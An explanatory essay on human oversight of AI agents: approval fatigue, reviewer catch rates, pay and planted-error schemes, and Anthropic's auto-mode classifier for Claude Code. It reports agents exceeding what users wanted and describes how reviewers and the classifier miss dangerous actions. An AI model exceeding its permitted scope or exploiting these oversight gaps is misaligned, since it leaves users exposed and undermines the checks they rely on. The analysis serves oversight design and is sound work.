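An agent gets no help from a person who clicks "approve" without reading the request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people approve one prompt after another to keep an agent working, and gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. The basic model leaves out this effect, which researchers call approval fatigue.

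### A fixed share of unchecked approvals

Suppose the person approves a share r of requests without checking. The agent's own choice then goes ahead, and it is right with probability p. On the remaining requests, the outcome is right with probability h. Asking therefore improves the chance of a right outcome by (1 − r)(h − p), and the value of asking is

(1 − r)(h − p)L − c

The required confidence becomes

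p* = h − c/((1 − r)L)

Rubber-stamping affects the threshold in the same way as making each question take longer. If half of all requests are approved without checking, the threshold for a two-minute question is the same as for a four-minute question when every request is checked. The table shows the effect on the folder agent, with h = 0.95, L = 100, c = 2 and p spread evenly between 0.80 and 1.

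| Share unchecked, r | Required confidence | Ask rate | Average loss if the agent allows for r | Average loss if it ignores r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 65% | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 55% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 25% | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| 0.87 | 0.80 | 0% | 10 | 10.6 |

When r is above about 0.87, asking is never worthwhile. But changing the ask rate recovers very little of the loss caused by missing checks. At r = 0.5, the average loss is about 8.5 whether or not the agent adjusts its ask rate, so getting the reviewer to read the requests would help far more.

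An inattentive reviewer is less dangerous than an inaccurate one. Approving without checking never turns a right decision into a wrong one, so its only direct harm is wasted time. High stakes can therefore make asking worthwhile even if the reviewer sometimes approves without checking, but never if the reviewer is less accurate than the agent. With r = 0.8 and L = 1,000, the required confidence is 0.94 and the agent should ask on 70% of decisions.

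The formula also assumes that an unchecked approval takes as long as a careful one. That is roughly true if most of c is the wait for someone to return to their desk. If most of it is reading time, a quick click takes much less time. Suppose 0.5 of the 2 minutes is interruption and 1.5 is reading. At r = 0.8, the required confidence is then 0.91 instead of 0.85, and the ask rate is 55% instead of 25%. If a click took no time, r would not change the threshold.

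The average loss also depends on which requests the reviewer skips. If the folder agent asks on 65% of decisions and the reviewer checks a random half of them, the average loss is 8.5. If the reviewer checks the half where the agent is least sure, the loss is 7.5, and the agent could reduce it to 6.8 by no longer asking about the unchecked half.

Approval without checking is less of a problem when the agent asks for information. A person can't answer "Which time zone defines a business day?" by simply approving, although they can still pick the first option on the list.

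### When each request uses up attention

A fixed r is unrealistic, since people probably check less carefully when they get more requests. Suppose r is 0.8 times the ask rate, so that a reviewer who gets every decision approves 80% of them without checking, and a reviewer who gets a quarter of the decisions approves 20% of those without checking. The agent always sends the cases it is least sure of.

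| Ask rate | Share unchecked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 8.2 |
| 37% | 30% | 7.8 |
| 57% | 45% | 8.2 |
| 65% | 52% | 8.6 |
| 100% | 80% | 11 |

The best ask rate is 37%, far below the basic model's optimum of 65%. Asking about everything is worse than never asking, which has an average loss of 10.

An agent that measured r correctly and applied the formula to each case would still ask too often, because the formula treats r as fixed, while each question makes the reviewer a little less careful with all the others. The agent would settle at 57%, the rate at which the last question it asks is just worth the two minutes it takes. If several agents share one reviewer, each agent's questions also reduce the attention given to the other agents' questions.

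In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) found the same kind of optimum in a simulation. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge, as safe (42), needing approval (52) or ones that should be blocked (31). Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases and a language model scored the rest. A guard program then sent every action at or above a cut-off score to a simulated reviewer.

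The reviewer judges the first C requests perfectly. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each further request, until it levels off at 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches 20% at the 65th request.

| Reviewer's capacity, C | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard sends everything |
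|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan also worked out the best policy for a reviewer who never tires or makes mistakes. The guard should send that reviewer almost everything when the penalty is 50 for running an action it should have blocked and 1 for asking a needless question. So holding some requests back is safer only because reviewers tire.

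Turan says that the optimum follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that no human took part. The percentages also depend on the unusual mix of actions, two-thirds of which were dangerous. That share would presumably be much smaller in an ordinary coding session, so there would be less reason for the guard to interrupt. The simulation also doesn't account for the reviewer's time when it looks for the safest ask rate, and doing so would lower the optimum.

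Even so, an exhausted reviewer is much better than none in this simulation. With a capacity of 25, sending the reviewer every action lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, compared with 100% if no actions are sent.

### Asking less as the reviewer tires

If a person's attention declines during a session, the agent's threshold should also change during the session. Learning-to-defer methods train AI systems to decide which cases to hand to a person, but most assume that the person's accuracy never changes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system, FALCON, bases each decision on the current case and how many cases the person has already handled. It can hand over a hard case early and keep an equally hard one later, when the person is tired.

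They trained and tested FALCON with simulated people, whose accuracy rises briefly as they warm up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one test, the system sorted photographs into 100 categories. They averaged its accuracy over every way of dividing the work, from all-human to all-AI. When the simulated person stayed fresh, FALCON averaged 79.6% and the best older method 78.8%. When the person tired quickly, the averages were 72.4% and 67.4%.

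Fatigue also made it more useful to divide the cases between the person and the AI. When the person tired, a mixture did better than either alone, because the AI could take some of the cases that the person would otherwise have judged while exhausted. No division did better than using only the more accurate of the two if the person stayed fresh.

To make one test more realistic, Zhang and colleagues used a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' recall (the share of true cases they identified) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. They applied it to a simulated person classifying images of colon tissue, so only the curve came from real readers. FALCON again did better than the older methods.

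The effect of a 12-point drop on the ask rate depends on which errors become more common. If h fell by 12 points in the folder example, from 0.95 to 0.83, the ask rate should fall from 65% to 5%. But recall measures only missed cases. If a reviewer who never blocks a right deletion catches 66% of wrong ones instead of 78%, the ask rate should fall only from 87% to 85%. The simulated people in FALCON's tests fit the first case because their wrong answers replace the AI's, while a tired reviewer who simply approves is closer to the second.

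Tired people may raise more false alarms rather than become more lenient. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A reviewer who changed in this way would reject more correct proposals instead of rubber-stamping them.

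Mou and colleagues therefore don't assume any particular curve. Their system estimates the person's current reliability from whether their recent answers were right, so it can also respond if the person recovers after a break. They took some of their accuracy curves from nine real people who labelled simple photographs. All nine had passed the attention checks, yet their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. The researchers chose these nine because of that decline, so the nine cases are evidence that such declines happen, but not of how common they are.

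This method needs someone to verify the person's answers soon afterwards, which is difficult for approval requests because a wrong approval may look like a right one until something breaks.

### Why a rested reviewer might stop checking

Reviewers can also stop checking because they almost never find anything wrong. Their choice resembles the agent's choice of whether to ask, since checking takes time and helps only when the proposal is wrong. But the reviewer may bear all of the effort of checking and only part of the loss from a missed error.

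Suppose a check takes the reviewer 2 minutes, and a wrong deletion costs them 50 minutes while colleagues bear the other 50. If the reviewer can't tell which requests are risky, checking is worth their time only when the average chance of error among the requests they receive is above

(1 − h) + 2/50 = 0.09

The figure is 0.07 for the whole team, which loses 100. The table shows what happens as the agent improves, assuming the reviewer knows how often its requests are wrong.

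| Range of p | Average error if the agent asks about everything | Ask rate under the basic rule | Average error among those requests | Best ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 1 | 10% (reviewer checks) | 65% | 13.5% (reviewer checks) | 65% |
| 0.85 to 1 | 7.5% (doesn't check) | 53% | 11% (reviewer checks) | 53% |
| 0.90 to 1 | 5% (doesn't check) | 30% | 8.5% (doesn't check) | Just under 20% |
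| 0.91 to 1 | 4.5% (doesn't check) | 22% | 8% (doesn't check) | 0% |

A better agent can produce worse results. In the first row, an agent that asks about everything has an average loss of 7, because the reviewer checks. The agent in the second row makes fewer mistakes, but if it still asks about everything, the reviewer stops checking and the average loss rises to at least 7.5. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse joint results because the person puts in less effort. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes a similar result from Susan Athey and her co-authors.

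Selective asking delays the problem because it keeps wrong proposals common enough for reviewers to have reason to look for them. In the third row, the agent should send only the 20% of cases it is least certain about. Some cases worth checking then go unreviewed, but this raises the average loss by only about 0.05.

By the fourth row, the agent has improved so much that no selection of requests contains enough errors to keep the reviewer checking. Asking therefore has no value, and the agent should stop. Under the basic model, it would still ask about 22% of folders.

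The reviewer's beliefs about the agent matter as much as its true error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI system's ability affect their effort. A reviewer who thought the agent made half as many errors as it does would stop checking even in the first row.

### The price of keeping people alert

The employer could pay reviewers to make up the difference. In their 2025 paper "The Human-AI Contracting Paradox", Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon studied how much this would cost. The paradox is that the more reliable the AI becomes, the more an employer has to pay to keep people checking it.

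Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the result. In a simple version of their model, the AI is wrong with probability q. The reviewer chooses an effort level x between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that they correct an error. The effort costs them x²/2, and the employer can't observe it, so pay depends on results. Suppose the reviewer receives W for every correct result. A small increase in effort raises their expected pay at the rate qW and their effort cost at the rate x, so they choose

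x = qW

An employer who wants reviewers to catch 80% of errors must therefore pay W = 0.8/q per correct result. That is 8 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 80 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and 800 if it is wrong 0.1%. The reviewer's effort costs only 0.32 in each case, and almost all the pay is for results that would have been correct without review.

Yin and colleagues prove that if reviewers' pay depends only on whether results are correct, it has to grow without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This holds even for more elaborate schemes, including bonuses for high overall accuracy and random spot checks. The result depends on pay never being negative. An employer who could fine reviewers heavily for missed errors wouldn't need to pay so much on average, but few people would accept such a contract.

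According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, Bastani and Cachon expect firms to respond by limiting or delaying their use of advanced AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Relying entirely on advanced AI corresponds to an ask rate of zero.

These models assume self-interested reviewers and leave out professional pride, habit and fear of embarrassment, which could keep people checking after the money no longer justifies it. Knowledge at Wharton warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but that conclusion comes from the theory. Experiments that count how many planted or natural errors reviewers catch are a better test.

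### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to send fewer requests. This protects attention and takes less of everyone's time, but the agent then handles more cases alone, and the reviewer gets less practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people's skill fades when the AI does the work and grows when they deal with its failures. To keep their skill constant, people must work on at least this share of cases:

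γ/(φq + γ)

Here γ is how quickly unused skill fades, φ is how quickly people learn from the AI's failures, and q is how often the AI fails. If φ is ten times γ, the share is 50% when the AI fails on 10% of cases and 91% when it fails on 1%. A firm would lose most of the time savings it hoped for.

That result assumes that people learn nothing from checking work that turns out to be correct. *The Institutional Window* also considers the case where they do learn from it. If checking correct work teaches as much as finding an error, the required share in this example is only about 9%, however rarely the AI fails. The harm from asking less therefore depends heavily on how people learn, which the model doesn't establish.

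Rewards for vigilance work best when they target the cases where vigilance matters. In the folder example, making the reviewer bear the full loss of 100 would lower their checking threshold from 9% to 7%, the same as the team's. But penalizing only wrong approvals would encourage the reviewer to reject anything doubtful. Giving people more authority may also help. Stanford HAI reports that in Athey's model a firm may do better to leave decisions to a person, even if the AI would decide more accurately, because people with the final say pay more attention.

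Yin and colleagues propose planted errors as a remedy. The employer deliberately makes a small share s of the AI's outputs wrong and pays the reviewer a bonus b for each one corrected. In the simple model, the reviewer then chooses a catch rate of x = sb, whatever the AI's own error rate. If 5% of tasks are planted, an 80% catch rate requires a bonus of 16. The average bonus per task is then 0.05 × 16 × 0.8 = 0.64, compared with about 80 per task under pay for correct results when the AI is wrong 1% of the time.

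A few planted errors could also restart checking in the folder example without any bonus. In the last row of the table, 8% of requests are wrong. If slightly more than 1% of all requests were planted errors, the overall error rate would rise above 9%. This would work only if missing a planted error counted against the reviewer as much as missing a real one.

To plant errors, someone has to create them and know the right answers, and reviewers have to spend time on requests that serve no other purpose. If a planted error is an agent action, such as a deletion, the software must make sure it never runs, even if the reviewer approves it. Reviewers must also be unable to recognise the planted errors without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing artificial errors with real mistakes the AI has made, which look natural but may be scarce.

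In two tests on existing data sets, the full method reduced the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% in one and 70% in the other. The method also chose which items to send for labelling, so the saving doesn't come from planted errors alone. Both tests assumed that people respond to bonuses exactly as the model predicts, so the results don't show whether real reviewers would respond that way.

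Mitchell and colleagues recommend changes to the work itself, including adding deliberate friction at important points, rotating reviewers and training them to notice when they are tired. Friction makes each question take longer, but it can still reduce the average loss. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of requests without checking them. Requiring the reviewer to answer a short question about each request before approving it raises c from 2 to 3 minutes and lowers r from 0.8 to 0.5. The agent's ask rate should then rise from 25% to 45%, and the average loss falls from 9.9 to 9.0. If the extra step lowered r only to 0.75, the average loss would rise slightly.

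Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests making the AI's weaknesses easier to predict. Knowledge at Wharton reports that people can oversee an AI system with less effort when it is reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others, because they know where to look. An agent could get part of this benefit by stating in each request what it is unsure about, for example that two folders have the same name and only one has a backup. The reviewer could then check that one point in a few seconds. But if the agent is wrong about its own weaknesses, the reviewer will look in the wrong place.

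## How often do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Paid professional testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands in an experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, Claude Code used to ask users before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on its individual and team plans to auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the experiment as part of the case for the change.

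### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Auto mode also judged the same commands.

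| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same throughout.

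Adding the testers as a second check would also have helped little, raising the share of commands stopped from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the ones it allowed, so commands that got past auto mode tended to get past the testers too. The 5% figure is very imprecise because it is based on six cases.

The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to developers in general. Anthropic published the results itself, without peer review, to support a change to its own product. The testers weren't working in their own codebases and had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results can't show whether a few people catch most dangerous commands or everyone catches a few. Anthropic also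 doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers blocked.

Data from real use point in the same direction. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval because their work is riskier.

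### How the automated check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check. This version automatically allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the action. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it reasons through the case before making a final decision.

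The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. This also removes one source of shared errors.

The company tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The quick answer alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases. Adding the reasoning step cut wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised the share of missed cases to 17%. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate with the reasoning step could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

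In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant to allow, so it may be worth asking them even if they are bad at spotting dangerous commands.

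When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason. According to Anthropic, the agent then usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

### When a third of the requests are wrong

People caught far more in a study where bad requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

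Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't require but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action raises the catch rate to 68%.

Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions and had no other work to do, while Anthropic's testers saw commands in the middle of a coding task, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to how common the errors were. In another group of 44 people, a model handled the easier actions first, so participants saw only ten prompts, seven of which were overreach. They blocked 53.9%, so a shorter list with a higher share of bad requests didn't visibly help.

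### Putting the catch rate into the model

Let d be the catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, and suppose that the reviewer never rejects a right one. If a proposal is wrong with probability q, asking prevents an expected loss of qdL and costs c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

q > c/(dL)

The error probability needed to justify a prompt is about 7 times higher at d = 0.136 than with a perfect reviewer (d = 1), and 20 times higher at d = 0.05. The table applies this to the folder agent, with L = 100, c = 2 and p spread evenly between 0.80 and 1. If the agent never asks, the average loss is 10.

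| Catch rate, d | Error probability that justifies a prompt | Ask rate | Average loss if the agent follows the rule | Average loss if it always asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 90% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | 3.3% | 83% | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.17 | 11.8% | 41% | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| 0.136 | 14.7% | 26% | 9.9 | 10.6 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0% | 10 | 11.5 |

A reviewer like the ones in Yan's study cuts the average loss by about 4 minutes per decision. A reviewer like Anthropic's average tester cuts it by only about 0.1 minutes, even if the agent asks only when it should. With a reviewer who has already seen 50 prompts, the agent should not ask at all, because the agent's chance of error is never above 20%.

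These figures assume that each prompt takes two minutes, but a reviewer who catches so few mistakes probably takes much less. Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At that speed, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes is worth asking whenever the chance of error is above about 1%. Quick, careless approval can therefore be better than no check, as long as the interruption itself does little harm.

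Asking a person to review an action is harder to justify once an automated check has already run. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are dangerous and the check blocks 89% of those, so about 0.22% of the actions that get through are dangerous. If the person catches 5% of these, as the testers did, a two-minute prompt is worthwhile only when a mistake would lose more than about 290 hours. If the person catches 60%, the threshold is 25 hours.

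Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The formula supports this advice, since L can be very large for such changes. Someone who sets out to review one important change will probably also catch more mistakes than someone clicking through their fiftieth prompt of the day.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

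Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve without reading, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone doesn't show what share of mistakes reviewers catch. If reviewers never reject a correct proposal, the share they reject is qd, the agent's error rate times the share of errors they catch. A 3% rejection rate could mean that 3% of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch them all, or that 22% are wrong and reviewers catch 13.6% of them.

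Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic sees this as evidence that people review plans more carefully, which may be true, but plans also give people more to disagree with. A user can reject a sensible plan because it isn't what they had in mind, whereas few people have strong views about a command that lists the files in a folder.

Users' settings are a clearer sign of what they think of the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had at least once bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. These users had decided that the questions weren't worth answering, though they may have been wrong.

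Hospitals have a longer record of the same problem. Prescribing software warns doctors when an order looks dangerous, and doctors can override the warning, much like a user who clicks "approve". *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, gives average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The share of overrides that were medically appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

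Two studies show that the rate at which doctors override warnings is a poor guide to how often they are wrong to do so. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors overrode 60% of 24,849 warnings about drug interactions, and 68% of a sample of those overrides were appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78% of 4,120 warnings about drugs and kidney function, but only 29% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. If both samples were typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about 19% of the interaction warnings and 55% of the kidney warnings. These estimates are rough, partly because the interaction sample came only from the doctors with the highest override rates.

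Some systems give so many unnecessary warnings that overriding most of them is the right response. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 7.3% of 382 warnings were clinically relevant, but the researchers had chosen drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode. Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests were wrong, either by planting errors or by checking the decisions afterwards.

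### Fatigue, rarity or trust?

A reviewer might miss an error because they are tired, because errors are rare, or because they trust the agent. Fatigue should lower the catch rate as the reviewer handles more prompts, even if errors are common. Rarity should lower it even for a rested reviewer. Trust should lower it whether or not the agent deserves that trust. The remedies also differ, since a break helps a tired reviewer but not one who has never seen the agent fail.

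In Anthropic's study, the fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% mixes fatigue with the other two causes. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester was more tired, had seen only ordinary requests, and had more reason to trust the agent. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so the testers who got it late may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even early in the session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so most of the misses can't be due to anything that built up over time.

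*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of fatigue. Cognitive overload comes from too much work and too many uninformative alerts, while desensitisation comes from seeing the same alert repeatedly. In the kidney study, prescribers who received more than 20 warnings overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for the others. Either kind of fatigue could explain the gap, but so could differences between the two groups' patients.

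The evidence on rarity is much stronger, because researchers have varied it in controlled experiments. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. According to a later study of the same problem, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players missed 8% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, and 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

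*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications to measure how the rarity of targets affects both people's ability to tell targets from everything else (sensitivity) and the amount of evidence they want before they report a target (the criterion). Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it shifted the criterion towards "nothing there" by 1.80 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Professionals seem to be affected in much the same way as novices.

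This would mean that a reviewer who approves an agent's dangerous command can often recognise such commands, but has come to need stronger evidence before rejecting one. Training reviewers to recognise them may therefore help less than changing how often they expect to see them.

Feedback can make the problem worse. The shift was about 0.97 standard deviations larger in experiments where people were told after each picture whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who are repeatedly told there was nothing to find learn to expect nothing. A developer whose approvals keep turning out fine learns much the same thing. This complicates the earlier finding by Berger and colleagues that people may work better with AI when they get feedback, because most of that feedback will be reassuring if the AI is rarely wrong. But short bursts of searches with many targets have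 made people more willing to report targets afterwards, when targets were rare again, which gives some support for planting errors among an agent's requests.

Rarity probably doesn't explain all of Anthropic's result. When only 1% of pictures contained a target, people in the search experiments still found about 70% of the targets, far more than the testers' 13.6%. The searchers knew what they were looking for, while nobody had told the testers to expect a dangerous command. That difference may explain the rest of the gap, or the coding task may have distracted the testers.

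Trust is harder to separate from the rarity of errors, because people usually learn to trust an agent by seeing it make few mistakes. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés with AI recommendations whose quality he varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and assessed candidates less accurately than those with the worse one. Fatigue can't easily explain this, since both groups had the same number of résumés to read. But the better AI also made fewer mistakes, so the recruiters may have relaxed because errors were rare, because they trusted the system, or both.

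### What developers say about their own checking

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

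The interviews contain examples of each cause. One person said there were too many requests to go through. The same person had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after seeing similar requests repeatedly. Others check less once an agent has done well several times. Time pressure was another cause, which none of the experiments above tested. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something said they read none of the code and shipped it once it seemed to work.

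About 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 64% said they look harder at unexpected requests. If so, the catch rate should rise with the stakes, and using one value of d for every prompt would understate how useful people are on the most serious requests. But the commands that Anthropic's testers approved were clearly dangerous, which is a reason to doubt this. Someone who is skimming may not notice that a request is dangerous, and so may not take extra care over it.

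The survey relied on volunteers, many recruited through social media and professional contacts, and people may overestimate their own diligence. It also doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch. Even careful reading isn't always enough, since one interviewee approved an action and the agent did something different from what they expected. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline. An agent that stopped asking because of such approvals might be responding only to its user's fatigue.

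## What changes when one person answers for many agents?

A person who supervises several agents can answer only one question at a time, so each question delays the others. Heavy users already supervise several agents at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the company's own users at the 99th percentile regularly generated more than 60 hours of work a day with Codex, its coding agent. That takes at least three agents running at the same time, even if they run day and night.

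The basic rule leaves out this delay because it considers one question at a time. Let a be the loss that a question causes by delaying or displacing other questions. The agent should then ask when

(h − p)L > c + a

and its required confidence falls to h − (c + a)/L.

### How capacity sets the ask rate

Suppose several folder agents share one reviewer and each makes ten decisions an hour. As before, h = 0.95, L = 100, c = 2 and p is spread evenly between 0.80 and 1. Under the basic rule, each agent asks 6.5 questions an hour, which take the reviewer 13 minutes to answer. Four agents fill 52 minutes of the reviewer's hour, but five would need 65. The reviewer can answer only 30 questions an hour, so groups of five or more should send just the 30 most valuable.

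| Agents | Share of decisions the reviewer can answer | Price of shared attention, a | Required confidence | Ask rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 0 | 0.93 | 65% | 5.8 |
| 5 | 60% | 1 | 0.92 | 60% | 5.8 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 | 0.86 | 30% | 7.0 |
| 20 | 15% | 10 | 0.83 | 15% | 8.3 |

With ten agents, the least valuable question that still fits into the hour is about a folder with p = 0.86. Answering it takes 2 minutes and saves 9, a net gain of 7, so any question that replaces it must have a net gain of more than 7 minutes.

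Without a limit on the reviewer's time, doubling the stakes on every folder would raise the ask rate from 65% to 70%. With ten agents, the ask rate stays at 30% and *a* rises from 7 to 16. If the higher stakes lead the reviewer to spend four minutes on each question, they can answer only 15 an hour, and the ask rate should fall to about 15%.

Stakes still affect which folders the agents ask about. If the stakes double on only half of the folders, the agents should ask about 45% of those. Their ask rate on the other half should drop from 30% to 15%, even though nothing about those folders has changed, because the reviewer's time is now better spent on the higher-stakes ones. If the reviewer is already fully occupied, a test of whether agents respond to stakes should therefore vary the stakes from case to case.

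Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved a general version of this rule for a predictive model that can pass a limited share of cases to people. The best policy passes a case to a person when the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than a threshold that depends on the limit. If the limit doesn't restrict the policy, the threshold is zero, because their problem has no separate penalty for asking.

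A person with limited attention must also decide how much effort to give each case. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied photographs used to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of cases and an algorithm on 4%, but dividing the cases between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Leaving some images to the algorithm frees doctors' time, and part of the gain came from using that time to have several doctors look at each remaining image. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so those should be left to it even if its errors count for much more than a doctor's.

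### Waiting for a reviewer who still has time

The table assumes that questions arrive at convenient intervals. When they arrive at random, some have to wait even if the reviewer has time for all of them. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies queueing theory to this problem. For one reviewer who can answer μ questions an hour and receives λ, the average wait in hours before the reviewer starts on a question is

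(λ/μ)/(μ − λ)

If a reviewer can answer 30 questions an hour, each question waits about 2 minutes when 15 arrive per hour, 18 minutes when 27 arrive and 58 minutes when 29 arrive. The four folder agents send 26 an hour, so their questions would wait about 13 minutes, and *a* is above zero even with four agents. *SARC* concludes that designers can't choose an escalation rule separately from the number of reviewers. Wang and colleagues give the example of OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, which can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight.

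The threshold can also change with the length of the queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) modelled a language model that either answers a query or sends it to experts who are always right. Their experiments set penalties of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting query, and the experts finish a query in 35% of rounds. According to their formula, if no more queries are coming, the system should ask when the model's accuracy is below 69% with an empty queue, but only below 27% with five queries waiting. These figures include only the new query's own wait. If more queries are coming, sending this one to the experts may delay them too, which is a further reason not to ask.

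A system that doesn't know its own accuracy has another reason to ask, since in this model it learns whether an answer was right only after an expert reviews it. If it becomes too confident about one kind of query, it stops asking and never discovers the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately pessimistic estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come back. The pessimistic estimate helped most on a set of medical questions where the system's confidence was a poor predictor of its accuracy. A policy that treated the confidence as accurate had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as their best learning method.

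### Search, ask or carry on working

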